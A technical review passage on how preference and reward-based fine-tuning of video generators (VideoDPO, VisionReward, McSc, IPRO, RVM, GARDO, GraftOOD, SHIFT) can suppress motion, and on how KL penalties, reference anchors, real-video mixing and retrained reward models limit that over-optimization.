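VideoDPO's combined score, OmniScore, uses automatic measures much like those in VBench. Smoothness, flicker, subject consistency, imaging quality, aesthetic quality and dynamic degree each have a weight of 4, and text alignment has a weight of 1. Dynamic degree therefore has 16% of the total weight. A motionless clip gets a perfect score on smoothness, flicker and subject consistency, which together have 48%.

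Liu and colleagues generated four clips for each of 10,000 prompts written by users and formed one pair per prompt. They also gave some pairs more weight in the loss:

pair weight = (p_max / √(p(s_w)·p(s_l)))^α

Here p(s) is how often a score near s occurs among all the clips, p_max is the frequency of the most common score, and α sets the strength of the weighting. Suppose the most common score range contains 4% of clips, the winner's range 1% and the loser's 0.25%. At α = 1, the pair gets a weight of 8. The formula measures how rare the two scores are, so two clips with nearly identical, unusually high scores would also get a large weight, even though the weighting is intended to emphasize pairs with a clear difference.

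The table shows VBench results before and after tuning three open generators.

| Generator | Total | Dynamic degree | Smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter2 | 80.44 → 81.93 | 42.50 → 32.64 | 97.73 → 92.18 | 96.85 → 95.69 |
| T2V-Turbo | 80.95 → 81.80 | 27.78 → 29.86 | 87.27 → 88.85 | 96.12 → 96.10 |
| CogVideo | 79.30 → 79.80 | 31.25 → 38.89 | 89.64 → 88.64 | 95.58 → 94.67 |

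VideoCrafter2 lost almost a quarter of its dynamic degree while its total score rose. Large gains in matching the prompt made up for the loss. The score for scenes, for example, rose from 55.29 to 71.07. Smoothness and consistency also fell, so the loss of movement did not make the videos more stable. The other two generators gained movement under the same procedure, so a combined score does not always suppress it. But the totals do not show which of the three generators lost movement.

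The totals also overstate the method's gains, because OmniScore and VBench rely on similar measures. VideoCrafter2's scores hardly changed on two scorers trained on human preferences, with PickScore staying at 20.65 and HPS going from 0.258 to 0.261. Supervised fine-tuning on the winning clips alone lowered VideoCrafter2's total to 78.78, which suggests that the generator learned something useful from the rejected clips.

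Several ablations on VideoCrafter2 support combining the scores before choosing pairs. Choosing winners by text alignment, aesthetic quality or subject consistency alone lowered the untuned model's total score to 80.20, 79.65 and 77.05, respectively. Choosing by subject consistency even lowered subject consistency, from 96.85 to 94.25. Liu and colleagues also chose 10,000 pairs separately for each of four dimensions and trained on all 40,000, which gave a total score of 78.26. Pairs chosen this way can contradict each other, because a clip that wins on movement may lose on smoothness.

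The evidence for the pair weights is less certain. According to the published ablation, removing the weights (α = 0) lowers the VBench total from 81.93 to 80.89. But the VBench results for α = 0 and 0.5 exactly match those from a different experiment, where the generator made two or three clips per prompt instead of four, so one set may be a copying error.

### Requiring a winner on every dimension: VisionReward

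Xu and colleagues call their rule multi-dimensional preference optimization (MPO). One clip dominates another if it scores at least as high on every one of VisionReward's nine dimensions. This is the Pareto comparison from the previous section, applied to single videos.

In their main experiment, CogVideoX-2B generated four clips for each of about 22,000 prompts. They kept roughly 9,400 of the 132,000 or so possible pairs, or 7%. If nine dimensions were unrelated and had no ties, one clip would dominate the other in only 0.4% of pairs, compared with 25% for three dimensions. Tied answers and positive correlations between dimensions increase the share of pairs that qualify.

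To compare the two rules directly, Xu and colleagues tuned CogVideoX-5B for 300 steps on about 5,000 pairs chosen by each rule. Both rules also required a minimum gap in total score, which the team lowered from 0.8 to 0.6 for the strict rule to get enough pairs. About 72% of the pairs chosen by total score already satisfied the strict rule, so the two datasets were similar. The table shows VisionReward's scores after tuning.

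| Training | Text alignment | Quality | Dynamic | Preservation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.733 | 0.660 | 0.053 | 0.653 | 4.303 |
| DPO, pairs by total score | 1.697 | 0.680 | 0.034 | 0.741 | 4.515 |
| DPO, strict rule | 1.766 | 0.688 | 0.042 | 0.721 | 4.573 |

The strict rule prevented the loss of text alignment and still gave the higher total. It also reduced the drop in the Dynamic score from 36% to 21%. For the smaller generator, CogVideoX-2B, the strict rule raised stability from 0.272 to 0.309, but Dynamic fell from 0.047 to 0.036. The model's scores on four VBench dimensions, which did not include dynamic degree, changed by at most about three points.

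Movement fell even though no winner had a lower Dynamic score than its loser, probably in large part because of VisionReward's weights. The Dynamic dimension has four questions about object motion and four about camera motion, but only two of the camera-motion questions affect the score. All four object-motion questions have a weight of zero because each had a slightly negative correlation with people's preferences, and the fitting procedure sets negative weights to zero. A clip of a sprinter filmed with a fixed camera therefore gets the same Dynamic score as a frozen clip, and the frozen clip can win if its other scores are at least as high.

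This does not explain why camera motion also fell. The rule allows ties, so many pairs may be tied on camera motion. In those pairs the winner is better in other qualities, such as stability, which may be easier to reproduce with a still camera. The choice of loss also matters. With MaPO, a preference loss that uses no reference model, the strict rule left Dynamic at 0.055, slightly above the untuned model, but the total rose only to 4.321.

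Stricter versions of the rule did worse. Requiring the winner to be at least as good on each of 20 sub-dimensions gave a total of 4.539, and requiring it on each of the 64 questions gave 4.514. To keep 5,000 pairs under these versions, Xu and colleagues had to accept pairs whose two videos had closer total scores.

Discarding pairs can also hurt by removing prompts. In the VideoDPO experiments, dropping the least distinct quarter of the pairs lowered VideoCrafter2's total score from 81.93 to 81.42, and dropping three quarters lowered it to 80.08. A developer who uses a strict rule can compensate by generating more clips per prompt, though this takes more computing time. It also helps to check which prompts disappear, because if prompts about running and dancing rarely produce a clip that is best on every score, the remaining data will be mostly about calm scenes.

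### Correcting for movement: McSc

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between movement and visual quality in their scores, so clips with little movement tended to win. Their reward model is a vision-language model that reasons about each dimension before comparing two videos overall. They trained it on 121,100 videos from five public datasets. On VisionReward's test set, it agreed with people on 81.5% of clear pairs, compared with 72.1% for VisionReward.

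They used this model to label 10,000 pairs and trained VideoCrafter2 on them with the movement weights. The table compares the results on VBench.

| Training | Total | Dynamic degree | Smoothness | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.44 | 42.50 | 97.73 | 96.85 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.47 | 40.06 | 96.15 | 95.90 |
| VideoDPO | 81.93 | 32.64 | 92.18 | 95.69 |
| McSc, object motion only | 83.15 | 40.57 | 96.07 | 96.04 |
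| McSc, camera motion only | 82.81 | 38.65 | 95.33 | 96.79 |
| McSc, both | 83.97 | 43.26 | 97.88 | 97.24 |

Only the full version kept VideoCrafter2's movement. Its movement score was 0.76 points higher than the untuned model's, which is too small a difference to count as an increase without repeated runs. The full version also improved smoothness and consistency, and it beat supervised fine-tuning and VideoDPO on motion and visual quality in a human evaluation of 100 groups of videos. Yang and colleagues also tuned Wan2.1-1.3B, raising its VBench total from 83.96 to 85.71, compared with 84.82 for VideoDPO and 85.07 for Flow-DPO. They did not report dynamic degree for Wan2.1-1.3B.

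The comparison with VideoDPO does not isolate the effect of the movement weights. McSc used a different reward model and trained for 20 passes over the pairs, while VideoDPO's 3,000 steps amount to about 2.4 passes. Yang and colleagues compared different losses on the same labels, but they used only VBench scores and did not report dynamic degree for plain DPO on those labels. The better reward model may have preserved much of the movement by itself.

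There is also a problem with the published formula:

loss = −log σ(β·[w_l·D(x_l) − w_w·D(x_w)])

When a still clip beats a lively one, the winner's weight falls, so the generator moves less strongly toward the still clip. But the two weights always add up to 2, so the loser's weight rises. In the earlier example, this makes the push away from the lively clip C 38% stronger than in ordinary DPO. Multiplying the whole loss for such a pair by a number below 1 would weaken both the pull toward the still clip and the push away from the lively one, which seems closer to the stated purpose.

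A movement correction can also reward poor movement. If the winner's camera shakes and the reward model scores the shaking as camera motion, the winner's weight goes up. The smoothness and consistency scores in the table show no sign of this in VideoCrafter2. The risk is greater with a simple measure of movement such as optical flow.

### Checking movement before training

Developers can detect much of this bias without training a model by measuring the movement in the winner and loser of each pair. If the winner has less movement in 65% of pairs, for example, DPO will probably reduce movement. Comparing this share across prompt types would also show whether the bias comes mainly from scenes that call for little movement anyway.

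One possible remedy is to choose the winner by combined score but require it to have at least 70% as much movement as the loser. In the example with three clips, this rule would reject A over C, where the ratio is 50%, and accept B over C, where it is 75%. It discards fewer pairs than a strict comparison of movement. It also gives no credit for extra movement, so it creates less incentive for shake than a bonus would. None of these papers tests this rule, and the right percentage would depend on how accurately the developer can measure movement.

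Another approach is to make both clips in a pair move alike. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, DenseDPO does this by adding some noise to a real video and generating both clips from the result. Both keep the overall motion of the original, so neither can easily be preferred just for moving less. People then mark which clip is better in each short segment, so the generator is trained on where a defect occurs instead of on a single judgment of the whole clip.

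## Keeping the model near a reference

DPO's loss includes a comparison with the reference model. Methods that train on reward scores don't limit how far the model moves from the reference unless the developer adds a constraint, usually a KL penalty. For flow models, developers compute this penalty from the velocities that the tuned and reference models predict.

### From KL divergence to a difference in velocity

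When a sampler adds noise, each step draws the next latent from a Gaussian distribution. The predicted velocity determines the center μ of that distribution, and the sampler's noise schedule determines its spread. The tuned and reference models use the same schedule, so only their centers differ. For two Gaussians with the same variance s², the KL divergence is:

KL = ‖μ − μ_ref‖² / (2s²)

The variance of one step is σₜ²·Δt, where σₜ is the noise scale and Δt the step size. Changing the velocity by one unit moves the center by Δt·[1 + σₜ²(1 − t)/(2t)]. Substituting both gives the form printed in the *LongCat-Video Technical Report*:

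KL = (Δt/2)·[1/σₜ + σₜ(1 − t)/(2t)]²·‖v − v_ref‖²

Suppose the latent is a single number, with t = 0.5, Δt = 0.1 and σₜ = 1. The factor in front of the squared difference is then 0.1125. If the tuned model predicts a velocity of 0.8 and the reference model predicts 0.6, the squared difference is 0.04, and the penalty for this step is 0.1125 × 0.04 = 0.0045.

Adding up the divergences at each step gives the divergence between the two models' entire sampling paths. This is at least as large as the divergence between their finished videos, because different paths can lead to the same video. The penalty is therefore somewhat stricter than the objective requires.

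With a deterministic sampler, σₜ is zero, so the formula can't be used. Methods that use such samplers usually add fresh noise to finished clips and penalize the plain squared difference in velocity on those noised clips. Choi and colleagues describe this penalty as an approximation to the KL term.

### Why LongCat-Video reweights the penalty

LongCat-Video uses the noise scale σₜ = √(t/(1 − t)), which simplifies the formula to:

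KL = (9/8)·Δt·[(1 − t)/t]·‖v − v_ref‖²

With equal step sizes, the same difference in velocity produces a penalty 19 times smaller at t = 0.95 than at t = 0.5. Video samplers also tend to take small steps at high noise, which reduces the penalty further. LongCat-Video trains only on the first six of 16 sampling steps, where the noise is strongest, so without a correction the penalty would nearly vanish on those steps.

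The gradient from the reward also shrinks at high noise, but only in proportion to √(Δt(1 − t)/t), the square root of the penalty's factor. As the noise increases, the penalty therefore weakens faster than the reward. To correct both, the developers multiply the reward loss by √(t/(Δt(1 − t))) and the penalty by t/(Δt(1 − t)). The gradients with respect to the velocity are then:

- **Reward:** −(3/2)·A·ε, where A is the advantage and ε the injected noise
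- **Penalty:** (9/4)·β·(v − v_ref)

Neither depends on t or Δt any longer, so a given departure from the reference costs the same at every noise level.

LongCat-Video sets β to only 0.0003, but a penalty this small can still have an effect over many clips. For one clip with an advantage of 1 and a velocity difference as large as the injected noise, the reward's gradient is about 2,200 times the penalty's. Because the noise is random, different clips largely cancel in their contributions to the reward's gradient, while the penalty always pulls toward the reference.

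In practice, t and Δt cancel only approximately, because the derivation assumes the noise scale above, but the developers cap the noise added in a single step at 0.45 to keep sampling stable. Reweighting made training more stable in their ablation, but they reweighted the reward loss and the penalty together, so the result can't show how much the reweighted penalty contributed.

### The reward determines the direction

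The formula for the optimum implies a simple rule for any two kinds of video, a and b:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p_ref(a)/p_ref(b)]·exp((r_a − r_b)/β)

Suppose the reference model makes still videos 10% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 point higher than moving ones. The odds of a still video start at 0.1/0.9 = 0.111. At β = 1, tuning multiplies the odds by e, or 2.72, which raises them to 0.302, so still videos make up 23% of the output. At β = 0.25, tuning multiplies the original odds by e⁴, or 54.6, and their share rises to 86%.

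Suppose the developer adds a motion reward that gives moving videos 1 extra point. The two kinds of video then score the same, so the exponential equals 1 and the share stays at 10% for any β. The table also shows what happens when the motion reward is slightly too weak or too strong.

| Score advantage of still videos | Still videos at β = 1 | Still videos at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no motion reward) | 23% | 86% |
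| 0.2 (motion reward too weak) | 12% | 20% |
| 0 (gap closed) | 10% | 10% |
| −0.5 (motion reward too strong) | 6% | 1.5% |

A motion reward can help even if it is inexact. At β = 0.25, one that leaves a gap of 0.2 prevents most of the damage. If the reward is too strong, the model produces almost no still videos, even for prompts that call for a calm scene.

A developer could instead keep the faulty reward and raise β to about 2.2, which would hold still videos to 15%. But the higher β would limit good changes equally, because the penalty contains no information about which changes are good. If the reference model produces well-formed hands in only 10% of its clips, and the reward model correctly scores those clips 1 point higher, their share would also rise only to 15%.

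GRPO's normalization also changes the effective strength of β. Maximizing r/σ − β·KL is equivalent to maximizing r − βσ·KL, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With β = 0.1, a group whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02 is trained as if β were 0.002 on the original reward scale. The penalty is therefore weakest relative to the reward in groups whose clips hardly differ, which is where errors in the reward model matter most. Dividing by the largest standard deviation in the batch, as LongCat-Video does, avoids this.

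### IPRO: a penalty over several steps

The clearest video evidence on the strength of the penalty comes from work on faces. In image-to-video generation, the person in the starting image often turns into someone slightly different as they move, especially if the face is small. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces IPRO to prevent this. Its reward is the similarity of face features computed by ArcFace, the face-recognition network described earlier.

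ArcFace is differentiable, so IPRO can send the reward's gradient directly back into the generator instead of comparing clips in a group. To save memory, it does so only through the last four of eight sampling steps. The KL penalty covers the same four steps:

penalty = sum over the steps of ωₜ·‖v − v_ref‖²

where ωₜ is the weight of each step. The generator computes its own latents from pure noise during training, so the penalty applies to the states that the model actually reaches when it makes a video.

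Shen and colleagues tried several ratios of penalty weight to reward weight on a 27-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, judge whether each face looked unnaturally rigid, which they counted as reward hacking. The row without a penalty comes from a separate ablation.

| Penalty weight ÷ reward weight | Face similarity | Videos judged over-optimized |
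|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.5780 | 7% |
| No penalty | 0.7544 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.7215 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.6942 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6371 | 9% |

Face similarity is highest in the run with the most rigid faces, so a developer looking only at the reward would train without a penalty. Raising the ratio from 1 to 10 lost about a fifth of the similarity gain and removed most of the rigid faces. Raising it from 10 to 100 lost half of the remaining gain and reduced the rate of rigid faces by only one percentage point. Shen and colleagues chose a ratio of 10.

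The same study supports the point about direction. IPRO compares each generated face with all the faces in a real video of the person, which show several angles and expressions. When Shen and colleagues removed this comparison but kept the penalty on drift, 52% of the videos were over-optimized, almost as many as without the penalty. The rate fell to 10% only when they used both.

These rates depend on one automatic judge's yes/no answers, and Shen and colleagues don't report how often people agreed with it. In their user study, 96 volunteers compared the finished method with the untuned model on videos made from 50 images, and found that the finished method preserved identity better with about the same amount of motion. The dynamic degree fell slightly, from 19.45 to 19.17 for the large model and from 8.93 to 8.31 for an internal one. Those runs all used the penalty, so the numbers don't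 show how much movement it preserved.

IPRO also limits drift by training only part of the model. The large Wan2.2 model uses separate networks for high and low noise, and Shen and colleagues trained only the low-noise one, leaving the network that handles the early steps unchanged. In a comparison of which steps to train on, the low-noise steps gave higher face similarity than the high-noise ones (0.6942 against 0.6456) and a similar dynamic degree (19.17 against 18.98). Training on the low-noise steps suits identity, which depends on fine detail, but it would suit a motion reward less well because the early steps largely determine motion.

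### RVM: training with and without an anchor

Reward-based velocity matching (RVM), the method of Choi and colleagues, makes the anchor an optional part of the loss. RVM scores groups of clips, as GRPO does, and then adds fresh noise to each finished clip. The loss for one clip is:

loss = ½·[A·‖v − v_clip‖² + β·‖v − v_anchor‖²]

Here v_clip = ε − x₀ is the velocity for the generated clip, and A is the clip's normalized reward. Training moves the prediction toward v_clip when A is positive and away from it when A is negative. The anchor is the velocity predicted by another model, such as the untuned generator.

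Besides limiting drift, the anchor gives the loss a minimum when A is negative, provided β is large enough. Without the anchor, the loss would keep falling as the prediction moved further from the clip. Suppose the clip's velocity is 0.8, the anchor's is 0.5 and A is −0.5. With β = 1, the best prediction is (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, a limited move away from the clip. With β at 0.5 or below, there is no best prediction, and training keeps pushing the prediction away from the clip. In real training, several clips contribute at each noisy latent, so a minimum exists only if the average of A there is greater than −β.

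Choi and colleagues do not anchor the video generator to a reference model by default. A low learning rate, a cap on gradient size and a run of only 90 rounds limit how far the generator can move, but none of these pulls it back toward the reference.

One experiment on Wan2.1-1.3B compared three anchor settings, using results from the same part of training. All three models generated their test videos without classifier-free guidance (CFG), halving the number of network evaluations. The model trained without an anchor had the highest VBench total, 84.37, and scored 76.29 on the semantic score, which measures agreement with the prompt. Anchoring to the untuned model without guidance left the semantic score almost unchanged at 76.18. Anchoring to it with a guidance scale of 5 raised the semantic score to 78.88, with a total of 84.17.

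VBench's total weights the quality score four times as heavily as the semantic score, so the two totals imply that quality fell from about 86.4 to 85.5 with the guided anchor, cancelling out the semantic gain. The difference between the totals is too small to decide between the settings. Choi and colleagues' main results list a total of 84.13 for training without an anchor. This is 0.24 points below the figure in this comparison, a larger gap than the one between the two anchors.

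The semantic gain probably comes from guidance. The untuned model scored 65.73 without guidance and 80.64 with it, so the guided anchor's velocities carry information about the prompt that the unguided anchor's lack. However, the comparison doesn't separate the choice of anchor from its strength, because β was 0.01 for the guided anchor and 0.001 for the unguided one.

Neither the total score nor the semantic score isolates movement, but another comparison in the same work gives some indication of it. Choi and colleagues used RVM and two related methods to train SkyReels, an image-to-video generator, with the same rewards. One of the related methods, RAM, is equivalent to RVM with the frozen original model as its anchor and β = 1. The other, DiffusionNFT, anchors the model to a moving average of its own earlier versions.

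| Method | Anchor | Dynamic degree | Agreement with the starting image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, without guidance | – | 64.63 | 87.79 |
| RAM | Frozen original | 51.22 | 93.49 |
| DiffusionNFT | Moving average | 47.56 | 93.18 |
| RVM | None | 72.36 | 92.26 |

Both anchored methods lost movement even though the rewards included one for motion. RAM's dynamic degree fell to 51.22, although its anchor was a model that scored 64.63. The three methods also differ in how they sample and weight clips, so the anchor may not be the cause. But the results show that an anchor does not guarantee that motion is preserved, and that a run without one can preserve it when the rewards favor movement.

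### Centered Reward Distillation: a guided reference for images

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe a guided anchor in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*. Their evidence covers only image generation, with rewards for legible text and for following prompts about objects and their arrangement.

The method uses the same relation between rewards and log-probability ratios as DPO. To remove the unknown constant Z, DPO compares two outputs, while Zhu and colleagues subtract the weighted average over a group of images for the same prompt. Training then makes the centered log-probability ratios match the centered rewards divided by β. For example, if two images have rewards of 1 and 0 and β is 0.5, the log-ratio of the first should exceed that of the second by 2. Like Flow-DPO, the method uses errors in the predicted velocity in place of the log-probabilities.

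The reference in this ratio moves, following the tuned model as it improves. A fixed one would become a poor comparison once the two models had drifted far apart. But a moving reference causes two problems, and Zhu and colleagues deal with each separately:

- If the reference follows too closely, the ratio is near 1 for every image and contains almost no information. They therefore use separate copies of the model for generating images and for calculating the ratio, each with its own update speed.
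- A moving reference can't limit total drift, because the model and its reference can wander off together. They add a KL penalty toward the pretrained model, which never changes.

The fixed anchor uses classifier-free guidance (CFG), while the tuned model trains and samples without it. This makes sense because people normally use the pretrained model with guidance, so its guided output is the behavior to preserve. If the rewards carried no signal, the tuned model would just learn to imitate guided generation in a single pass. Zhu and colleagues also adjust the strength of the penalty for departing from the anchor according to the reward, to allow fast learning early and discourage exploitation of the reward model later.

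They report competitive rewards and less reward hacking, as measured by preference scorers they didn't train on. The closest test on video is RVM's guided anchor, which also improved agreement with the prompt.

A guided reference may have more or less movement than an unguided one. Choi and colleagues found that guidance raised the dynamic degree of Wan2.1 from 54.17 to 65.28 but lowered that of SkyReels from 64.63 to 47.97. A guided reference could therefore help preserve motion in Wan2.1 but reduce it in SkyReels.

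### GARDO: selective penalties and resets for images

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that most samples need no penalty. Under the above rule for two kinds of video, harm occurs only when the reward ranks the worse sample higher. Penalizing every sample also slows learning from those the reward model ranks correctly. Their experiments, like those of Zhu and colleagues, cover only images.

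To find the doubtful samples, GARDO compares the reward used for training with two other scorers, which rate aesthetics and general preference. For each image it calculates a win rate, the share of other images in the batch that it beats:

uncertainty = win rate on the training reward − average win rate on the other scorers

Suppose an image beats 95% of the batch on legible text, but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on preference. Its uncertainty is 0.95 minus the average of the other two, 0.25, which gives 0.70. This suggests that its high text reward doesn't reflect quality as the other scorers measure it. GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the batch.

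The method also replaces the reference model with the current model when the KL divergence exceeds a threshold or after a maximum number of steps. To encourage diversity, it also multiplies positive advantages by an image's distance from its nearest neighbor in the group, so good images count for more if they are unusual.

He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in separate runs for text accuracy and for GenEval, a test of prompts about several objects. The table shows the score each run was trained to improve, along with HPSv3, which none of the runs used in training. All the tuned models were trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

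| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 (text run) | GenEval | HPSv3 (GenEval run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
| Penalty on all images, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without the diversity rule, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

The ordinary penalty preserved general quality best but limited gains in the trained score. GARDO matched the trained scores of the runs without a penalty and lost much less quality than they did. Some trade-off remained, since HPSv3 in the GenEval run still ended below the untuned model's 9.70. The diversity rule accounts for a considerable part of the recovery, so the selective penalty and the resets explain only some of it. Applying a β of 0.04 to 10% of images averages 0.004 over all images, less than half the uniform penalty.

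For video, at least one of the comparison scorers would have to measure movement, or a frozen clip with clean frames would not count as uncertain. The win rates should compare clips made from the same prompt. Otherwise, a clip of a calm lake would count as uncertain just because it has less movement than a car chase. He and colleagues leave open whether the method is practical for video generators, because it requires running extra reward models.

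Resetting the reference weakens the penalty. If training reaches the optimum for a given β and the reference is then reset, the next optimum multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two rounds at β have the same result as one round at β/2. In the still-video example at β = 1, the share of still videos would be 23% after the first round, 45% after the second, 69% after the third and 86% after the fourth. Three resets would therefore lead to the same result as a single round at β = 0.25. Real runs stop short of each optimum, so the bias toward still videos would build up more slowly.

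### Choosing β, the reference and the time of a reset

As with DPO, values of β don't transfer between methods. The penalty weights range from 0.0003 in LongCat-Video to 1 in IPRO, but they multiply different quantities and the rewards have different scales, so a developer has to find the right range by experiment.

Before doing so, it is worth using the clips already scored for setting the weights to check whether the combined reward favors still clips over lively ones on prompts that describe action. If the stillest clips score clearly higher than the liveliest, changing the rewards or their weights will help more than any choice of β.

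Short runs with β values spaced by factors of ten, as in IPRO, then show the useful range of β. The following signs can help judge these runs.

| What to track | Penalty too weak | Penalty too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity difference from the original model | Rises quickly or erratically | Stays close to zero |
| Training reward | Rises while an independent scorer falls | Hardly rises, and lags far behind runs with a smaller β |
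| Videos from the same starting noise | Become stiff, still or alike | Look almost the same as before tuning |
| Dynamic degree on action prompts | Falls as training continues | Stays the same, even if it was too low to begin with |

The best setting is usually the smallest β that prevents the signs in the middle column, such as the ratio of 10 in IPRO's results. If movement falls even at a β that keeps the generator close to the original, the cause is more likely the reward.

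The frozen original model is the simplest reference and sets a fixed limit on drift. A guided version of it is worth testing if the tuned model will run without guidance. The developer should first measure the dynamic degree of both versions, because the tuned model will be pulled toward whichever one is the reference. If the original makes too many still videos, a strong pull toward it will preserve that fault. A better starting model, or a pull toward real videos, may be more useful in that case.

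A reset makes sense only when the penalty is holding back further improvement. The reward should have leveled off while the velocity difference is large, and a short trial with a smaller β should raise the reward again. The current model should also pass checks that the reward can't influence directly, such as an independent scorer, the dynamic degree on fixed prompts and a human comparison. GARDO's rule lacks these checks, and a large divergence can also mean that the model has begun to exploit its reward.

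After a reset, the penalty starts from zero however far the model has moved, so the developer should keep the original model and continue to measure the distance from it. A weak second penalty for moving away from the original, as in Centered Reward Distillation, would also limit total drift. If the checks fail, returning to an earlier checkpoint is safer than a reset, which would make the damaged model the new reference.

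## Real-video data, updated reward models and early stopping

Besides penalizing departures from the reference model, developers can limit over-optimization by mixing real videos into the training data, retraining the reward model as the generator changes, and stopping training before the generated videos get worse.

### Mixing examples into the update

In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) tuned Wan2.1-1.3B on HPSv3 alone, scoring each clip by the average of its best 30% of frame scores, as LongCat-Video does. They compared three tuning methods and found that methods that raised HPSv3 more produced videos with less motion.

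| Tuning method | HPSv3 | VideoAlign motion quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.86 |

The model whose videos hardly moved had the highest motion-quality score. When Fu and colleagues used that score as the reward in another run, it again rose while the dynamic degree fell. This fits the earlier concern that most motion-quality criteria are easier to meet when little moves. Adding a reward for optical flow to HPSv3 reduced the loss of movement but did not prevent it.

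Their remedy is a collection of 9,588 example videos, four for each of 2,397 prompts. In one of every six prompt groups, four of the eight clips are examples and the generator being tuned makes the other four, so examples make up about 8% of the training clips. All the examples come from other video generators, such as Seedance, Kling and Sora, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about real video, which Fu and colleagues list as untested.

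Every clip supplies a target for the predicted velocity:

target = v_old + a·(v_clip − v_old)

Here v_old is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the model, and v_clip is the clip's own velocity, as in RVM. For a generated clip, a is an advantage computed from the rewards of the generated clips in its group, while every example has an a of 1. If v_old is 0.5 and v_clip is 0.8, an example's target is 0.8, as in ordinary supervised training. With the same values, a generated clip with an advantage of −0.5 has a target of 0.35, which moves the prediction away from that clip. The reward model does not score the examples during training, so a lively example with some blurred frames has as much influence as a clean one.

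The method needs no separate weight for the supervised part, because the number of examples sets its strength. For a prompt with examples, the best prediction at a given noisy latent is:

v = (1 − w)·v_reward + w·v_example

The weight w is the probability that the latent came from an example. Near pure noise, latents from both sources look alike, so w is about 0.5 when half the group are examples. The examples therefore substantially influence the early sampling steps, which largely determine motion.

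The next table shows the effect of using examples in more of the groups, always with four per group.

| Training | Dynamic degree | HPSv3 | VisionReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.61 | 4.70 | 1.26 |
| Reward only (FlowAWR) | 4.86 | 8.10 | 5.11 |
| Examples in 1/6 of groups | 44.41 | 7.32 | 5.08 |
| Examples in 1/3 of groups | 45.72 | 6.94 | 4.76 |
| Examples in 1/2 of groups | 48.68 | 6.68 | 3.97 |

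When a sixth of the groups contained examples, the generator recovered most of its movement and kept 77% of the HPSv3 gain and nearly all of the VisionReward gain. When half the groups contained examples, it matched the untuned model's dynamic degree but kept only 58% of the HPSv3 gain and 70% of the VisionReward gain. With two examples per group instead of four, in a sixth of the groups, it had a dynamic degree of 31.41 and an HPSv3 score of 7.60.

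Fu and colleagues do not report a model trained on the examples alone, so some of the benefit may come from imitating better generators. Defects can also raise the dynamic degree. When Fu and colleagues added a standard supervised loss on the same examples to Flash-GRPO, the dynamic degree reached 58.26, well above the untuned model's, but in one of the published videos from this version, a character deforms while playing basketball.

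### Real clips and a motion reward

Training on real videos can reduce movement. *SHIFT* fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an image-to-video generator, on about 4,000 real clips with the ordinary denoising loss. The model's frames improved, but its dynamic degree fell from 0.67 to 0.33. *SHIFT* attributes the drop in movement to the loss, which doesn't explicitly reward strong movement, so the model can end up producing stable, nearly motionless videos.

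The researchers therefore combined supervised training with a motion reward:

loss = A·(error on a generated clip)² + (error on a real clip)²

A is the generated clip's advantage, computed without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The second term anchors the generator to real videos instead of to a reference model. If all the generated clips score the same, A is zero and only the supervised training remains.

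The reward comes from two networks that learn to distinguish real from generated videos by their motion. The first examines changes between neighboring frames, using the part of each pixel's brightness change that the estimated motion cannot explain:

δ = (change in brightness) + (velocity × brightness gradient)

Suppose brightness increases by 10 per pixel toward the right, and the pattern moves right by 2 pixels per frame. The brightness at a fixed point should then fall by 20, which gives δ = −20 + 2 × 10 = 0. If flicker makes the point 15 brighter than expected, δ is 15. A frozen clip also has δ = 0 everywhere, so a small δ can't serve as the goal. When the researchers minimized δ directly, the videos became blurry and static, so they instead gave the network a map of δ and let it learn which patterns occur in real videos.

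The second network covers longer periods. It tracks 1,024 randomly chosen points from the first frame through the clip and evaluates their velocities and whether they stay visible. The points change each time, so the generator can't optimize for a fixed set.

### Retraining the reward model

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the generator makes videos unlike those in the reward model's training data. *SHIFT* alternates between updating the generator and training both reward networks on real clips and the newest generated ones. If the generator finds a shortcut that raises its score, clips with that shortcut become new examples of generated video, and the networks learn to score them lower. This resembles a generative adversarial network, except that the generator receives only scores from the reward networks, not gradients.

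The ablation started from Stable Video Diffusion and compared all versions after seven epochs. "Matched noise" means the two parts of the loss use the same noise level in each training step. Motion score measures the amount of movement. FVD measures how far the generated videos' features are from those of real videos, so a lower FVD is better.

| Version | Appearance | Motion score | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
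| Untuned | 83.68 | 4.39 | 395.87 |
| Short-term reward only | 81.62 | 4.29 | 502.60 |
| + matched noise | 82.53 | 3.75 | 472.20 |
| + matched noise and reward updates | 83.06 | 3.75 | 451.20 |
| + matched noise and long-term reward | 82.48 | 4.14 | 460.00 |
| All components | 83.63 | 4.35 | 401.76 |

The short-term reward alone gave the highest VBench motion average, 91.01, but also the worst appearance and FVD in the table. The reward updates improved appearance and FVD, and the long-term reward restored movement, but the full version only returned to roughly the untuned model's values on these three measures. In the main experiment, it raised the VBench motion average from 85.89 to 86.70. The evidence that the full version prevents damage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it improves motion.

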